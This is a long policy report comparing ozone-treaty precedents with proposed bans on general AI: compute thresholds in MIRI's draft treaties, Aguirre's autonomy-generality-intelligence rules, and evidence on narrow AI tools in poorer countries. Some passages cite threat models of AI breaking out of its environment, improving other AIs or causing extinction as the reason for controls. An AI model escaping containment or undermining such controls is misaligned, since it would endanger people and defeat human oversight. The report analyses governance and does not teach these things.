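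The best-known exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to push the drug into the lungs. Drug companies needed years to develop and test inhalers with another propellant, and the parties were still granting exemptions well into the 2010s. The new inhalers worked as well as the old ones, but patients in the United States paid more for them because the cheap generic versions had used CFCs and were no longer sold.

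#### The substitutes' own harm

Many manufacturers first switched from CFCs to HCFCs, a related group of chemicals that still damage ozone, though far less. The parties later decided to phase out HCFCs as well, so some factories in poorer countries had to switch again.

HFCs, the next substitutes, do not deplete the ozone layer, but they do warm the climate. Scientists knew this by 1990, when HFC-134a was just entering production, and the Kyoto climate treaty of 1997 listed HFCs among the gases to control. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did not add HFCs to their treaty until 2016, when they adopted the Kigali Amendment as air conditioning was spreading quickly in hot countries.

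| Group | First limit on HFCs | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

Some very hot countries can also delay the limits for certain kinds of air conditioner.

HFCs were still an improvement on CFCs, even for the climate. By the treaty's figures, a kilogram of CFC-12 warms the planet as much as 10,900 kilograms of carbon dioxide over a century. A kilogram of HFC-134a, which replaced it in refrigerators, warms the planet as much as 1,430 kilograms, or about an eighth as much as CFC-12. The treaty's scientific panel expected in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

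### Comparing the two bans

| | Ethiopia's car ban | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Was a substitute ready? | Yes for cars in the capital, hardly at all in the countryside | Yes for spray cans, within a few years for refrigerators |
| Who paid? | Buyers, and the state through lower taxes | Rich countries paid poorer countries' agreed extra costs |
| Who got more time? | Firms assembling cars from kits, and importers of trucks | Developing countries |
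| What happened where the substitute fell short? | A few exemptions, and people kept their old vehicles | Exemptions for particular uses, which the parties reviewed |

Refrigerators were an easier case than cars partly because manufacturers dealt with the change, and the fund could pay for it factory by factory. A family whose new refrigerator contains HFC-134a plugs it into the same socket and keeps its food just as cold. The owner of an electric car has to find chargers, steady power and mechanics who know how to mend it. A law can stop imports of petrol cars in a day, but it can't supply these things. If narrow AI depends as much on supporting infrastructure and skills as electric cars do, a fund that paid only for the software would leave much of the problem unsolved.

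Ethiopia expected its ban to save foreign currency, so it had a reason to act without anyone else's money. A poor country that gave up CFCs bore a cost at home for a benefit that everybody shared, and China and India would not do so until others agreed to pay. A ban on general AI would be closer to the CFC ban, because its supporters want it mainly to prevent a catastrophe that would cross borders. Poorer countries could therefore reasonably ask others to help pay for it.

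The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries money and extra time to comply, but a ban on general AI might give them only the money. Damage to the ozone layer builds up with each kilogram of gas, so the protocol's parties could allow some countries ten more years, or let some patients keep their inhalers, and know roughly how much harm they were accepting. Supporters of a ban on general AI fear that a single system could be disastrous. If they are right, a grace period or an exemption for even one country could defeat the purpose of the ban, and poorer countries would have to make do with narrow AI from the first day.

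## What AI would stay legal under a ban on general AI?

Most narrow AI would stay legal under the leading proposals for a ban, though the strictest would require special permission for very large weather or protein models. The proposals differ much more over general-purpose models. Two draft treaties would let people keep using existing models but ban training new ones as big as the leading open models of 2025. These rules matter for cheap tools such as farm-advice apps, which may run on general-purpose models.

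### Five proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website has a draft treaty to prevent this, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a closely related draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It also explains the reasons for each rule at length.

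Both drafts forbid superintelligence, which they define as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so the drafts also limit training. They measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

- **Up to 10^22 FLOP.** Anyone may train a model without asking.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.** The developer must report the run in advance, and an international agency can monitor it or order a pause.
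- **Above 10^24 FLOP.** Training is illegal unless the agency grants an exemption.
- **Models older than the treaty.** Nobody may give one more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

Scher and colleagues want to halt AI progress before anyone builds general AI that could do AI research, because it might quickly produce superintelligence. Their draft would therefore ban general AI in practice, although its title mentions only superintelligence.

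In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre targets general AI itself, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He calls a system that lacks at least one of the three a tool, and he wants companies to keep building tools. Chapter 8 sets absolute limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. The training limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the draft treaties.

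*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. It would forbid AIs from improving other AIs, breaking out of their environment, operating without known bounds, or becoming generally intelligent enough to reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which has tens of thousands of signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. The Statement sets no threshold and lists no exemptions, so a government that accepted it would still have to decide which AI systems to prohibit.

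### Four ways to draw the line

#### Training compute

The draft treaties rely on training compute because a developer can estimate it before starting work and inspectors can check the estimate. They can check it because large runs need thousands of expensive chips that few companies make. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Before their draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed two compute thresholds, a "moratorium threshold" that no country could cross and a "danger threshold" above which countries would regulate AI.

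A fixed compute limit gets weaker with time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The drafts therefore restrict research into better training methods and let the agency lower the thresholds. The legal research group LawAI also warned, in comments on a Californian AI policy report, that improvements in computing and methods could make compute thresholds obsolete.

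Compute is also a poor measure of how general a model is. A weather model and a chatbot can use the same number of operations, but only the chatbot can write software.

#### Training data

A model trained only on weather records cannot give legal advice, however long it trains. A law could therefore permit models that learn only from data about a single field. Neither draft treaty sets such a limit, although both give inspectors supervised access to the training data for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

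A rule based on training data would work well for weather and protein models but badly for farm advice. A farm-advice model has to understand questions in everyday language, which developers usually teach it with huge amounts of general text. Regulators would have to ban such models or decide how much general text is too much.

#### Tested abilities

Aguirre defines general AI by what a system can do. In the *Appendixes* to his essay, a system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the world without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do many things that nobody specifically trained it to do, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. The more of these properties a system has, the more requirements it faces.

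| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, with a permanent off switch and other controls |
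| Above 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP per second | Illegal | Illegal |

Under Aguirre's proposal, a company could still build general AI below the compute limits if it could prove the system safe with a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of serious harm stays below an agreed level. Aguirre expects few to try, because developers would also be liable for any harm the system did, even if they had not been careless. Executives could face criminal penalties for the worst failures.

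A test of abilities measures what a model can do more directly than a count of operations does, but developers can run it only after they have built the model. If the model is dangerous, they may be tempted to use it, or someone may steal it. Aguirre calls it "a dangerous road" to develop systems first and then decide whether they are safe, so he adds the compute limits.

#### Permitted use

A law can also allow AI for listed purposes. Both draft treaties let the agency exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Such exemptions work best for a model that can do only the permitted job. A hospital might get an exemption for a large general-purpose model that answers patients' questions, but the same model could help somebody write malicious software. Once the developer publishes the model's parameters,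 anyone who downloads them can use the model for purposes the exemption doesn't cover.

### The compute of a small language model

The parameters of a model are the numbers that training adjusts. A token is a word or part of a word. For a language model, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer does for each parameter and each token. It does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter.

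Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^22, FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | The 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaties: report and await approval | 10^22 | 8.4 times over |
| Draft treaties: illegal without an exemption | 10^24 | 12 times under |
| Aguirre: report the compute | 10^25 | 120 times under |
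| Aguirre: illegal | 10^27 | 12,000 times under |

Under Aguirre's compute rules, a university could train this model without reporting how much compute it used. It would need permission under either draft treaty. In MIRI's version, inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the university may use only methods on the agency's approved list. Under Article IV of the book's version, the run counts as approved if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, although the agency can keep extending its review.

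A developer could not easily avoid the rules by training slowly on a few chips. The drafts require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. At full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, two months to train the 7-billion-parameter model, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. In practice, chips run well below full speed, so these times would be longer.

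With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a model of up to about 83 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. That is large enough for many purposes, but some models that companies were giving away in 2025 had used more compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so a new model trained with as much compute as either would be illegal. Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly to leave room for better methods, which would produce a more capable model from the same compute than was possible in 2025.

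The draft treaties don't try to abolish the bigger models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using the published models. They also want commercial services such as ChatGPT to keep running on chips that inspectors can monitor, using the versions that exist when the treaty takes effect.

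### A weather model, a protein model and a farm-advice service

The table gives the likely result for each tool. *A Narrow Path* and the Statement don't name these tools, so the results in their columns are based on each document's general aims.

| | Draft treaties | Aguirre | *A Narrow Path* | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Legal, with an exemption above 10^24 FLOP | Legal | Probably legal | Legal |
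| Protein model | Legal, with an exemption above 10^24 FLOP | Legal, perhaps with a safety case | Probably legal | Legal |
| Farm advice on an existing open model | Legal, with limits on further training | Probably legal, with possible limits on open release | Unclear | Legal |

#### Weather and proteins

Under the draft treaties, developers can train a weather model without permission if training takes less than 10^22 FLOP. Larger models require permission even if they can only forecast the weather, because the thresholds apply to every training run regardless of its subject.

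MIRI's draft also has a clause that permits and encourages research on specific applications, including climate modelling, drug discovery, medical diagnostics and materials science. But this clause applies to the restrictions on research and does not raise the compute thresholds. Scientists could freely study better ways to forecast storms but would still need an exemption to train a forecasting model above 10^24 FLOP. The exemption clause doesn't name weather forecasting, so the director-general would have to judge such a model safe, which should not be difficult if it only predicts rain and wind.

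Protein models could reach the limit too. If the same formula holds, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens that represent parts of proteins would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is illegal without an exemption. The exemption for medical technology would probably cover the model if its purpose was to design medicines.

The drafts differ on who can refuse an exemption. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could veto one, because they are the only initial members of the governing council. The book's treaty has a 15-member council that grants exemptions by a two-thirds majority. Ten of the seats go to countries elected from different regions, so those ten could approve an exemption for a crop or malaria model even if all five permanent members of the UN Security Council opposed it.

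Aguirre would regulate narrow scientific AI more lightly. He classes AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as strong in intelligence but not in generality. Under the rules in his table, its developers would need no permission to train it, though a national authority might want a safety case before release. The same rules would presumably apply to a weather model that outperforms human forecasters. In *Chapter 9* he writes that such tools can give humanity almost everything it wants from AI, although he concedes that some cures would take longer to find. He also warns that a narrow tool can be dangerous, for example if it helps someone design a chemical weapon.

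#### Farm advice

Suppose a company in Kenya downloads an open model with 7 billion parameters and trains it further on 100 million tokens of local farming advice so it can answer farmers' questions. By the same formula, this training takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^8, or 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the amount that would require a report under the draft treaties. If the company only gives the model instructions and documents to consult, without retraining it, the training limits don't apply.

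A much bigger project would also be legal. The drafts allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training for an older model, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion more tokens. A developer could use this training to teach the model an African language it handles badly, but would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP.

The company would have more trouble getting a better model to build on. Today it can wait for somebody else to publish one, but under the draft treaties, nobody could publish a new model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP without an exemption, and the research restrictions would slow improvements to smaller ones. The farm service could continue indefinitely, but it would probably improve much more slowly than farmers and their advisers had come to expect.

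For cheap AI, the two draft treaties differ most in their research restrictions. The book's version restricts improvements to the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", along with training methods optimised for "widely available or consumer hardware". Read literally, that could cover work on models that run better on an inexpensive phone. It also has no clause permitting research on specific applications, as MIRI's version does. MIRI's version restricts methods that would bring general-purpose systems closer to superintelligence or make such systems dramatically cheaper to develop, which should leave much more room for a model that diagnoses crop disease offline. But both versions restrict the design of more efficient AI chips, so the hardware for such tools might stop improving even where the software could improve.

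Under the draft treaties, the Kenyan company counts only the training it adds to an older model, but Aguirre would add the compute used to train the original. He would also count a larger model's compute toward any small model trained on its output. A company that trained a tiny model on answers from a model of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have to report the tiny model, although its total would be a tenth of his limit. Counting this way prevents developers from hiding a powerful model's contribution, but it could make a phone app count as a very large system.

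Aguirre classes GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as strong in generality but not in autonomy or intelligence. A farm service built on a similar model would have one strong property, so it would need at most a safety case. A newer model that also matched human experts would have two and would require audits. Aguirre also wants strong restrictions on publishing powerful models, because users can remove the safety measures from downloaded models. The Kenyan company might then have to use a model on its owner's servers, which requires a connection and usually a fee.

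Whether *A Narrow Path* would allow AI farm advice depends partly on its rule against AIs that improve other AIs. In an online discussion of the plan, one of its authors said that the rule applies only to "found systems", meaning AI that a computer finds by mathematical optimisation rather than software that people write, and so leaves most innocuous software alone. Another participant replied that the definition seems to cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. The participant is right about the definition, which would also cover weather and protein models. But a weather model doesn't improve other AIs, so it should not break the rule. A farm service might, if its developers used a large model to write the examples that trained a smaller one.

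### What the drafts offer poorer countries

None of the thresholds is higher for poorer countries. In principle, poorer countries lose less from the thresholds than rich countries do, because hardly anyone in a poorer country is training models above 10^24 FLOP. Companies and universities in poorer countries mostly lose the chance to use new models that others would have trained.

The book's treaty does let members make voluntary contributions for various purposes, including "beneficial uses of safe AI". This is much weaker than the Montreal Protocol's fund, which pays poorer countries' agreed extra costs. Members must also pay for the agency itself, on a scale based on the United Nations' own. Under the same article in MIRI's draft, the members of the governing council fund the regular budget, which would spare poorer countries the bill, but the article has no clause on voluntary help. Scher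 and colleagues suggest elsewhere that countries might join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

Both drafts rely more on pressure than on money to get countries to join. Under *Article I* of the book's treaty, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Members would normally refuse to sell any AI chips to a country outside the treaty, and would need the agency's authorisation to sell it other advanced chips. That second category starts with manufacturing methods that are now more than a decade old, so it includes the processors in modern smartphones. A poor country that stayed out in protest at the lack of money could find it harder to import the phones that run its cheap AI tools.

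Countries inside the treaty could buy AI chips from one another, and in the book's version the agency would approve such sales by default. Large groups of chips would have to be in declared facilities that inspectors can reach, for instance within 12 hours of an international airport. Most farm-advice services could avoid this requirement by renting computers abroad or by using less than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips.

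### What governments have adopted

As of late 2026, no government has adopted any of these proposals. The United States briefly had a milder rule that used the same measure. A 2023 executive order, later rescinded, required developers to register models above 10^26 FLOP, according to Keep the Future Human. The order did not limit the size of the models anyone could train.

MIRI expects any agreement to come in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for attacks such as hacking each other's critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips within their own borders. They would then warn each other of major training runs, and later negotiate limits that each could verify. Other countries would join after that, so poorer countries might have little influence over those limits.

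A ban's timing could also change what stays legal. Scher and colleagues were willing to leave existing models in use partly because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to help much in building superintelligence. Models have become considerably more capable since then. If some can now do dangerous work without further training, a treaty would have to control the use of models as well as the training of new ones. A farm-advice service built on a small, older model would probably not face such controls, but one built on a recent, much more powerful model might.

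## What has specialised AI done in poorer countries so far?

Specialised AI has helped some patients, pupils and farmers in poorer countries, mostly where they could act on its answers straight away. The evidence is strongest for reading medical images and promising for tutoring. Language models that advise health workers have had mixed results. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* makes the most ambitious case for specialised AI, but acknowledges that definitive evidence of faster growth, better jobs or better public services at scale is hard to find.

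### The case for small AI

Poorer countries have a shortage of experts. In 2019, sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with a world average of 16.7. A primary school teacher has about 40 pupils in a low-income country and about 15 in a rich one. Training enough doctors, teachers and farm advisers could take generations. The World Bank thinks AI could shorten the wait by letting people with less training do some of a specialist's work. For example, a nurse could screen a scan that would otherwise need a radiologist.

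According to the World Bank press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions.

This claim is about how fast expertise could spread, and the report's growth figures are much more modest. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises developing countries' potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year. After ten years, that would make an economy about 8% larger than it would otherwise have been. Fitting a century of 4.1% growth into a decade would require growth of about 49% a year. In the same scenario, rich countries' potential growth rises three times as much, from 1.2% to 3.6% a year.

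The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for any tool that works where electricity is scarce, connections are weak and devices are basic, so the term covers quite different technologies.

- **Small language models.** They answer questions much as large ones do, but with far fewer parameters. PROMPTS, a service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, uses a Swahili model that its developers adapted from Meta's Llama.
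- **Models for a single task.** Nuru diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf and runs on a phone with no connection.
- **Large models that people reach through a basic phone.** A caller to Ask Viamo Anything asks a question aloud, and a model in a distant data centre answers. The caller needs neither a smartphone nor the ability to read.

So "small AI" and narrow AI are not the same. Nuru is built as a narrow system, but PROMPTS and Ask Viamo Anything run on general-purpose models, and a ban could affect the future of those models.

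Small language models have improved quickly. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion could match that performance. At two bytes per parameter, the memory needed fell from more than 1,000 gigabytes to less than 8, which a good laptop can hold. But developers usually make these small models by adapting or compressing larger ones, so progress has depended on somebody building the larger ones first. Small models also do worse than larger ones on complex tasks and fail more often in unfamiliar conditions.

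The World Bank advises poorer countries to adopt existing tools first and then adapt them to local needs. It thinks few countries can afford to build the most advanced models. The largest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which is more than the annual GDP of many developing countries.

Tools that work in rich countries often fail elsewhere, so adapting them matters. In Nigeria, a tool for medical decisions recommended too many laboratory tests because it was trained on medical practice in richer countries. In Thai clinics, a Google tool for detecting eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting differed from that in its training images. Large language models also scored about 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French on a set of tests published in 2025,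 although newer models may have narrowed the gap.

### Who uses AI?

AI has spread quickly to middle-income countries but has hardly reached the poorest ones. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Many people in low-income countries are not online, so the share of the whole population using ChatGPT is even lower. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) puts low-income countries' share of all ChatGPT use at less than 1%.

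Among businesses, the gap looks much smaller. In a World Bank survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of those with 5 to 19 workers used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five employees. More than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed, and someone like a vegetable seller would not be in the sample. Firms that use chatbots also may not have benefited from them.

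### Tools built for one task

#### Monsoon forecasts

Farmers in India have to decide how much to spend on seed and fertiliser before they know what the monsoon will bring. A forecast can help them spend more when rain is likely to be good and avoid putting money into a crop that is likely to fail. Burlig and colleagues (2025) studied smallholders in the state of Telangana who received monsoon forecasts. According to the World Bank, some increased their farm spending by up to a third, and others made net savings of up to $560 each.

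Those figures are the largest effects, not averages, and farmers who spend more do not always earn more. The total benefit is a better measure, and it was more than half that of large irrigation schemes. Sending out forecasts requires no dams or canals, so they are one of the closer parallels to the mobile phone.

The World Bank describes the Telangana forecasts as AI-generated, but farmers would gain just as much from equally accurate conventional forecasts. AI can lower the cost of forecasting. Conventional methods require equipment that many poorer countries lack. Training an AI weather model also takes a great deal of computing, but running one may need only a laptop. Google's Flood Hub predicts river floods without long records from local gauges, and 80 countries can use it for free.

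#### Tuberculosis

Tuberculosis is curable, yet it kills more than a million people a year. Radiologists can find signs of it on a chest X-ray, but low-income countries have only about one radiologist per million people, compared with about 104 in rich countries. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended software as an alternative to human readers for these X-rays.

The software's usefulness depends on its sensitivity, the share of people with tuberculosis it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without tuberculosis it clears. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, using software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The software flags 90 of the 100 people with tuberculosis and 1,980 of the 9,900 without it, so the clinic must do 2,070 laboratory tests to confirm 90 cases. If the specificity were 90%, the clinic would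 need only 1,080 tests.

The Indian government compared Qure.ai's qXR with radiologists at clinics in Maharashtra and found the software more accurate and cheaper. A trial in Malawi found that screening with software helped get patients onto treatment. The results were worse in Nigeria, where health workers took portable X-ray machines to temporary camps. Adding the software to a simple symptom check found only eight more cases and raised the cost considerably.

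The World Bank concludes that the software is best value where clinics already take X-rays. A clinic that also has to buy the machine may find the package too expensive. Another consideration besides cost per case is that X-rays can reveal tuberculosis in people who have no symptoms yet and might otherwise infect others.

#### Eye disease and malaria

Diabetes can damage the retina and, without timely treatment, cause blindness. In Bangladesh, clinics that used AI to screen for this damage examined 39.5% more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients were 30.1% more likely to follow up a referral when AI graded their scans than when they had to wait for a person to grade them, probably because they got the result while they were still thinking about the scan.

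Subsidised malaria drugs are cheap enough that people without malaria take them. In Kenya, researchers used image-recognition software in drug shops and pharmacies to check the results of malaria tests, so that a programme could direct support to people who were infected. More customers took the test, and the cost of treatment per person with malaria fell.

Some accuracy figures are weaker evidence than this. Wadhwani AI, an Indian organisation, reports that its app Cough Against TB flags nine out of ten people with tuberculosis from the sound of a cough. That figure means little without the rate of false alarms, because an app that flagged everybody would catch every case. Nuru has beaten trained farm advisers at recognising diseased leaves, which is useful, but it improves a farmer's harvest only if he can do something about the disease.

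### Tools built on general-purpose models

#### Tutoring

De Simone and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in Nigeria in which pupils used an AI chatbot as a tutor. The pupils' overall test scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 up about 12 places. Their scores on the end-of-year school examination rose by 0.21 standard deviations.

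In Ghana, Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, which teaches mathematics by text message. Pupils used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, at a cost of about $5 per pupil, and their scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations. Rori combines an AI model with lessons written by people, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model.

The World Bank converts such gains into years of schooling, counting one standard deviation as at least 4.7 ordinary years in low- and middle-income countries. By that measure, the overall gain in Nigeria was worth almost a year and a half. The number is so large partly because pupils in these countries gain only about 0.21 standard deviations in an ordinary year.

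Nigeria and Ghana also had unusually large gains. The average across six experiments in five countries was 0.12. Pupils in crowded classrooms may have more to gain from a tutor, but small pilot studies are also more likely to be published if their results are good, and the World Bank warns that the published average may be too high.

AI tutors can also do harm. In Türkiye, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some pupils a tutor that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. These pupils did better than others while they had the tutor and worse after it was taken away, apparently because they had let it do the work for them. A version with safeguards largely avoided this harm. The best results have come where teachers supervised the tutoring and fitted it to the curriculum, so an AI tutor seems to need a teacher alongside it.

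#### Health advice

In a randomised trial in 40 health facilities, Vatsa and colleagues (2025) found that women with access to PROMPTS, the Kenyan service for mothers, learned more and sought care more often. Part of the benefit may come from the messages the service sends rather than from its answers to questions. More than 3 million people have enrolled, but that figure measures only the service's reach.

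Language models that advise health workers have been less successful. In a clinical trial in Kenya, a model checked health workers' work and alerted them to possible mistakes. The health workers kept better records and followed guidelines more closely, for instance on drugs and doses, but their patients' outcomes did not improve significantly. The advice may have made no difference to patients, or its benefit may have been too small for the trial to detect, since many people who visit a clinic would recover anyway.

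In a Nigerian study, the model did not reliably catch diagnoses that the health worker had missed. One likely reason is that it received only the health worker's notes, so if nobody asked a child's mother about fever, the model had no information about it. The health workers liked the advice but were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Researchers in Rwanda recorded consultations to make up for thin notes, but almost a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete. For now, the World Bank does not regard language models in frontline health care as a priority.

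#### Advice for businesses and farms

An AI assistant on WhatsApp advised owners of small Kenyan businesses on stock, customers and marketing. It helped only those whose businesses were already doing well, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow and putting it into practice. A struggling owner may get the same ideas but not know which one suits her shop.

Farm-advice apps face a similar difficulty. Human advisers have offered farmers the same kind of help for decades, and Mousa cites a review of randomised trials of such advice. Farmers often learned more and sometimes changed their methods, but the effects on yields and profits were inconsistent. Some farmers couldn't borrow money for seed and fertiliser, and others had nowhere to sell a bigger crop. An app can give advice more cheaply and in more languages than a visiting adviser, but it will face the same obstacles.

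### The evidence so far

Few tools have had a serious test. Sautmann and Weinert (2026) searched more than 280,000 papers for studies of AI in health care and found 9,762. Only 57 of these tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and health workers in places with few resources, and only 17 of the 57 measured whether the tool improved health, the quality of care or efficiency.

The table gives the main results as the World Bank reports them.

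| Tool | Underlying model | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monsoon forecasts, India | Forecasting system | Field study of smallholders | Benefits more than half those of large irrigation schemes |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, India | Narrow image model | Government comparison with radiologists | More accurate and cheaper |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, Malawi | Narrow image model | Trial | Helped patients to start treatment |
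| Tuberculosis X-rays, Nigeria | Narrow image model | Cost study in temporary camps | Eight more cases, at much higher cost |
| Eye screening, Bangladesh | Narrow image model | Field study in clinics | 39.5% more patients screened a day |
| Eye screening, Rwanda | Narrow image model | Comparison with delayed human grading | 30.1% more patients followed up referrals |
| Malaria test checks, Kenya | Narrow image model | Field study in drug shops | More testing, lower cost per infected patient |
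| Chatbot tutor, Nigeria | General-purpose | Randomised experiment | Scores up 0.31 standard deviations |
| Rori tutor, Ghana | General-purpose, with scripted lessons | Randomised trial | Scores up 0.36 standard deviations |
| PROMPTS, Kenya | Small general-purpose model in Swahili | Randomised trial in 40 facilities | More knowledge, more care sought |
| Clinical advice, Kenya | General-purpose | Clinical trial | Better practice, no significant change in outcomes |
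| Business advice, Kenya | General-purpose | Field study | Helped only businesses already doing well |

### Mousa's case against another leapfrog

Mousa thinks people who expect AI to repeat the success of mobile phones have overlooked what the technology needs to be useful. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Even where there is power, suitable data may be lacking. In a 2024 survey of doctors in Bangladesh, only 5% kept digital patient records. A tuberculosis model that had passed its tests elsewhere flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays in a South African study. The developers of an app for skin disease reported roughly 70% accuracy on mostly light-skinned patients. When researchers tried it on dark skin in Uganda, the right diagnosis was among its top five suggestions 17% of the time.

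Firms also need managers who can act on AI's advice. When researchers gave Indian textile firms free consultants to work alongside them, productivity rose by 17%, but slowly. Most firms did not adopt the consultants' practices on their own, although the information was free. Mousa concludes that managers learn mostly by doing, so written advice from a chatbot may not help them much.

Investors may not pay for the missing complements even if AI proves very valuable. Mousa points out that electricity has been valuable for 140 years and hundreds of millions of Africans still lack it. Several complements also tend to be missing at once, which makes supplying any one of them less rewarding.

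A calculation illustrates her point. Suppose a patient recovers only if the clinic makes the right diagnosis, has the drug in stock and keeps the patient in treatment, and that each of these happens half the time, independently of the others. The chance of recovery is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Software that made every diagnosis correct would double that to 25%, which is a very good result for one piece of software, but three-quarters of patients still would not recover.

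Her second argument is that poor countries have little of the work that AI speeds up most. In low-income countries, about 57% of workers are in agriculture and a third in services, compared with 3% and roughly 74% in high-income countries. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. Mousa argues that countries that avoid this disruption will also miss the boom, though some people find the lower figure reassuring because fewer workers would lose their jobs.

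Third, she argues that a lack of information is often not what holds people back. About 90% of women with breast cancer in the United States survive for five years, compared with 40% in South Africa. She doubts that earlier detection by AI would close much of that gap where chemotherapy is unaffordable and radiotherapy machines are rare. A midwife with an AI ultrasound scanner can spot a dangerous pregnancy, but the mother still needs to reach a hospital with a surgeon, blood and power in time.

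Finally, Mousa expects the gains to go mostly to people who are already well off. Per-person use of Anthropic's Claude is 4.6 times the world average in Singapore and a fifth of the average in Nigeria. The Kenyan business assistant fits her view too, since the stronger businesses got all the benefit.

### Where scarce expertise is worth more

The most natural reply is that AI matters more where experts are rare. Software that reads X-rays saves radiologists some time in a country with 104 of them per million people, but it may provide the only reading a patient gets in a country with one per million. Similarly, M-Pesa was most useful to people with no bank nearby.

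Mousa accepts that this could do a lot for people's welfare, but she distinguishes welfare from prosperity. The distinction is fair, since a country can treat tuberculosis earlier and remain poor. But health and schooling are a large part of what development is for, so her point gives more reason to doubt that AI will make poor countries rich than to doubt that it will improve their people's lives.

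Toby Tremlett, commenting on her essay, asked whether nurses with AI could leapfrog general practitioners. The Kenyan and Nigerian results are not yet encouraging for nurses who consult a language model about any patient who walks in. The evidence is much better for health workers who use AI for one well-defined job, such as reading a chest X-ray or a retinal scan.

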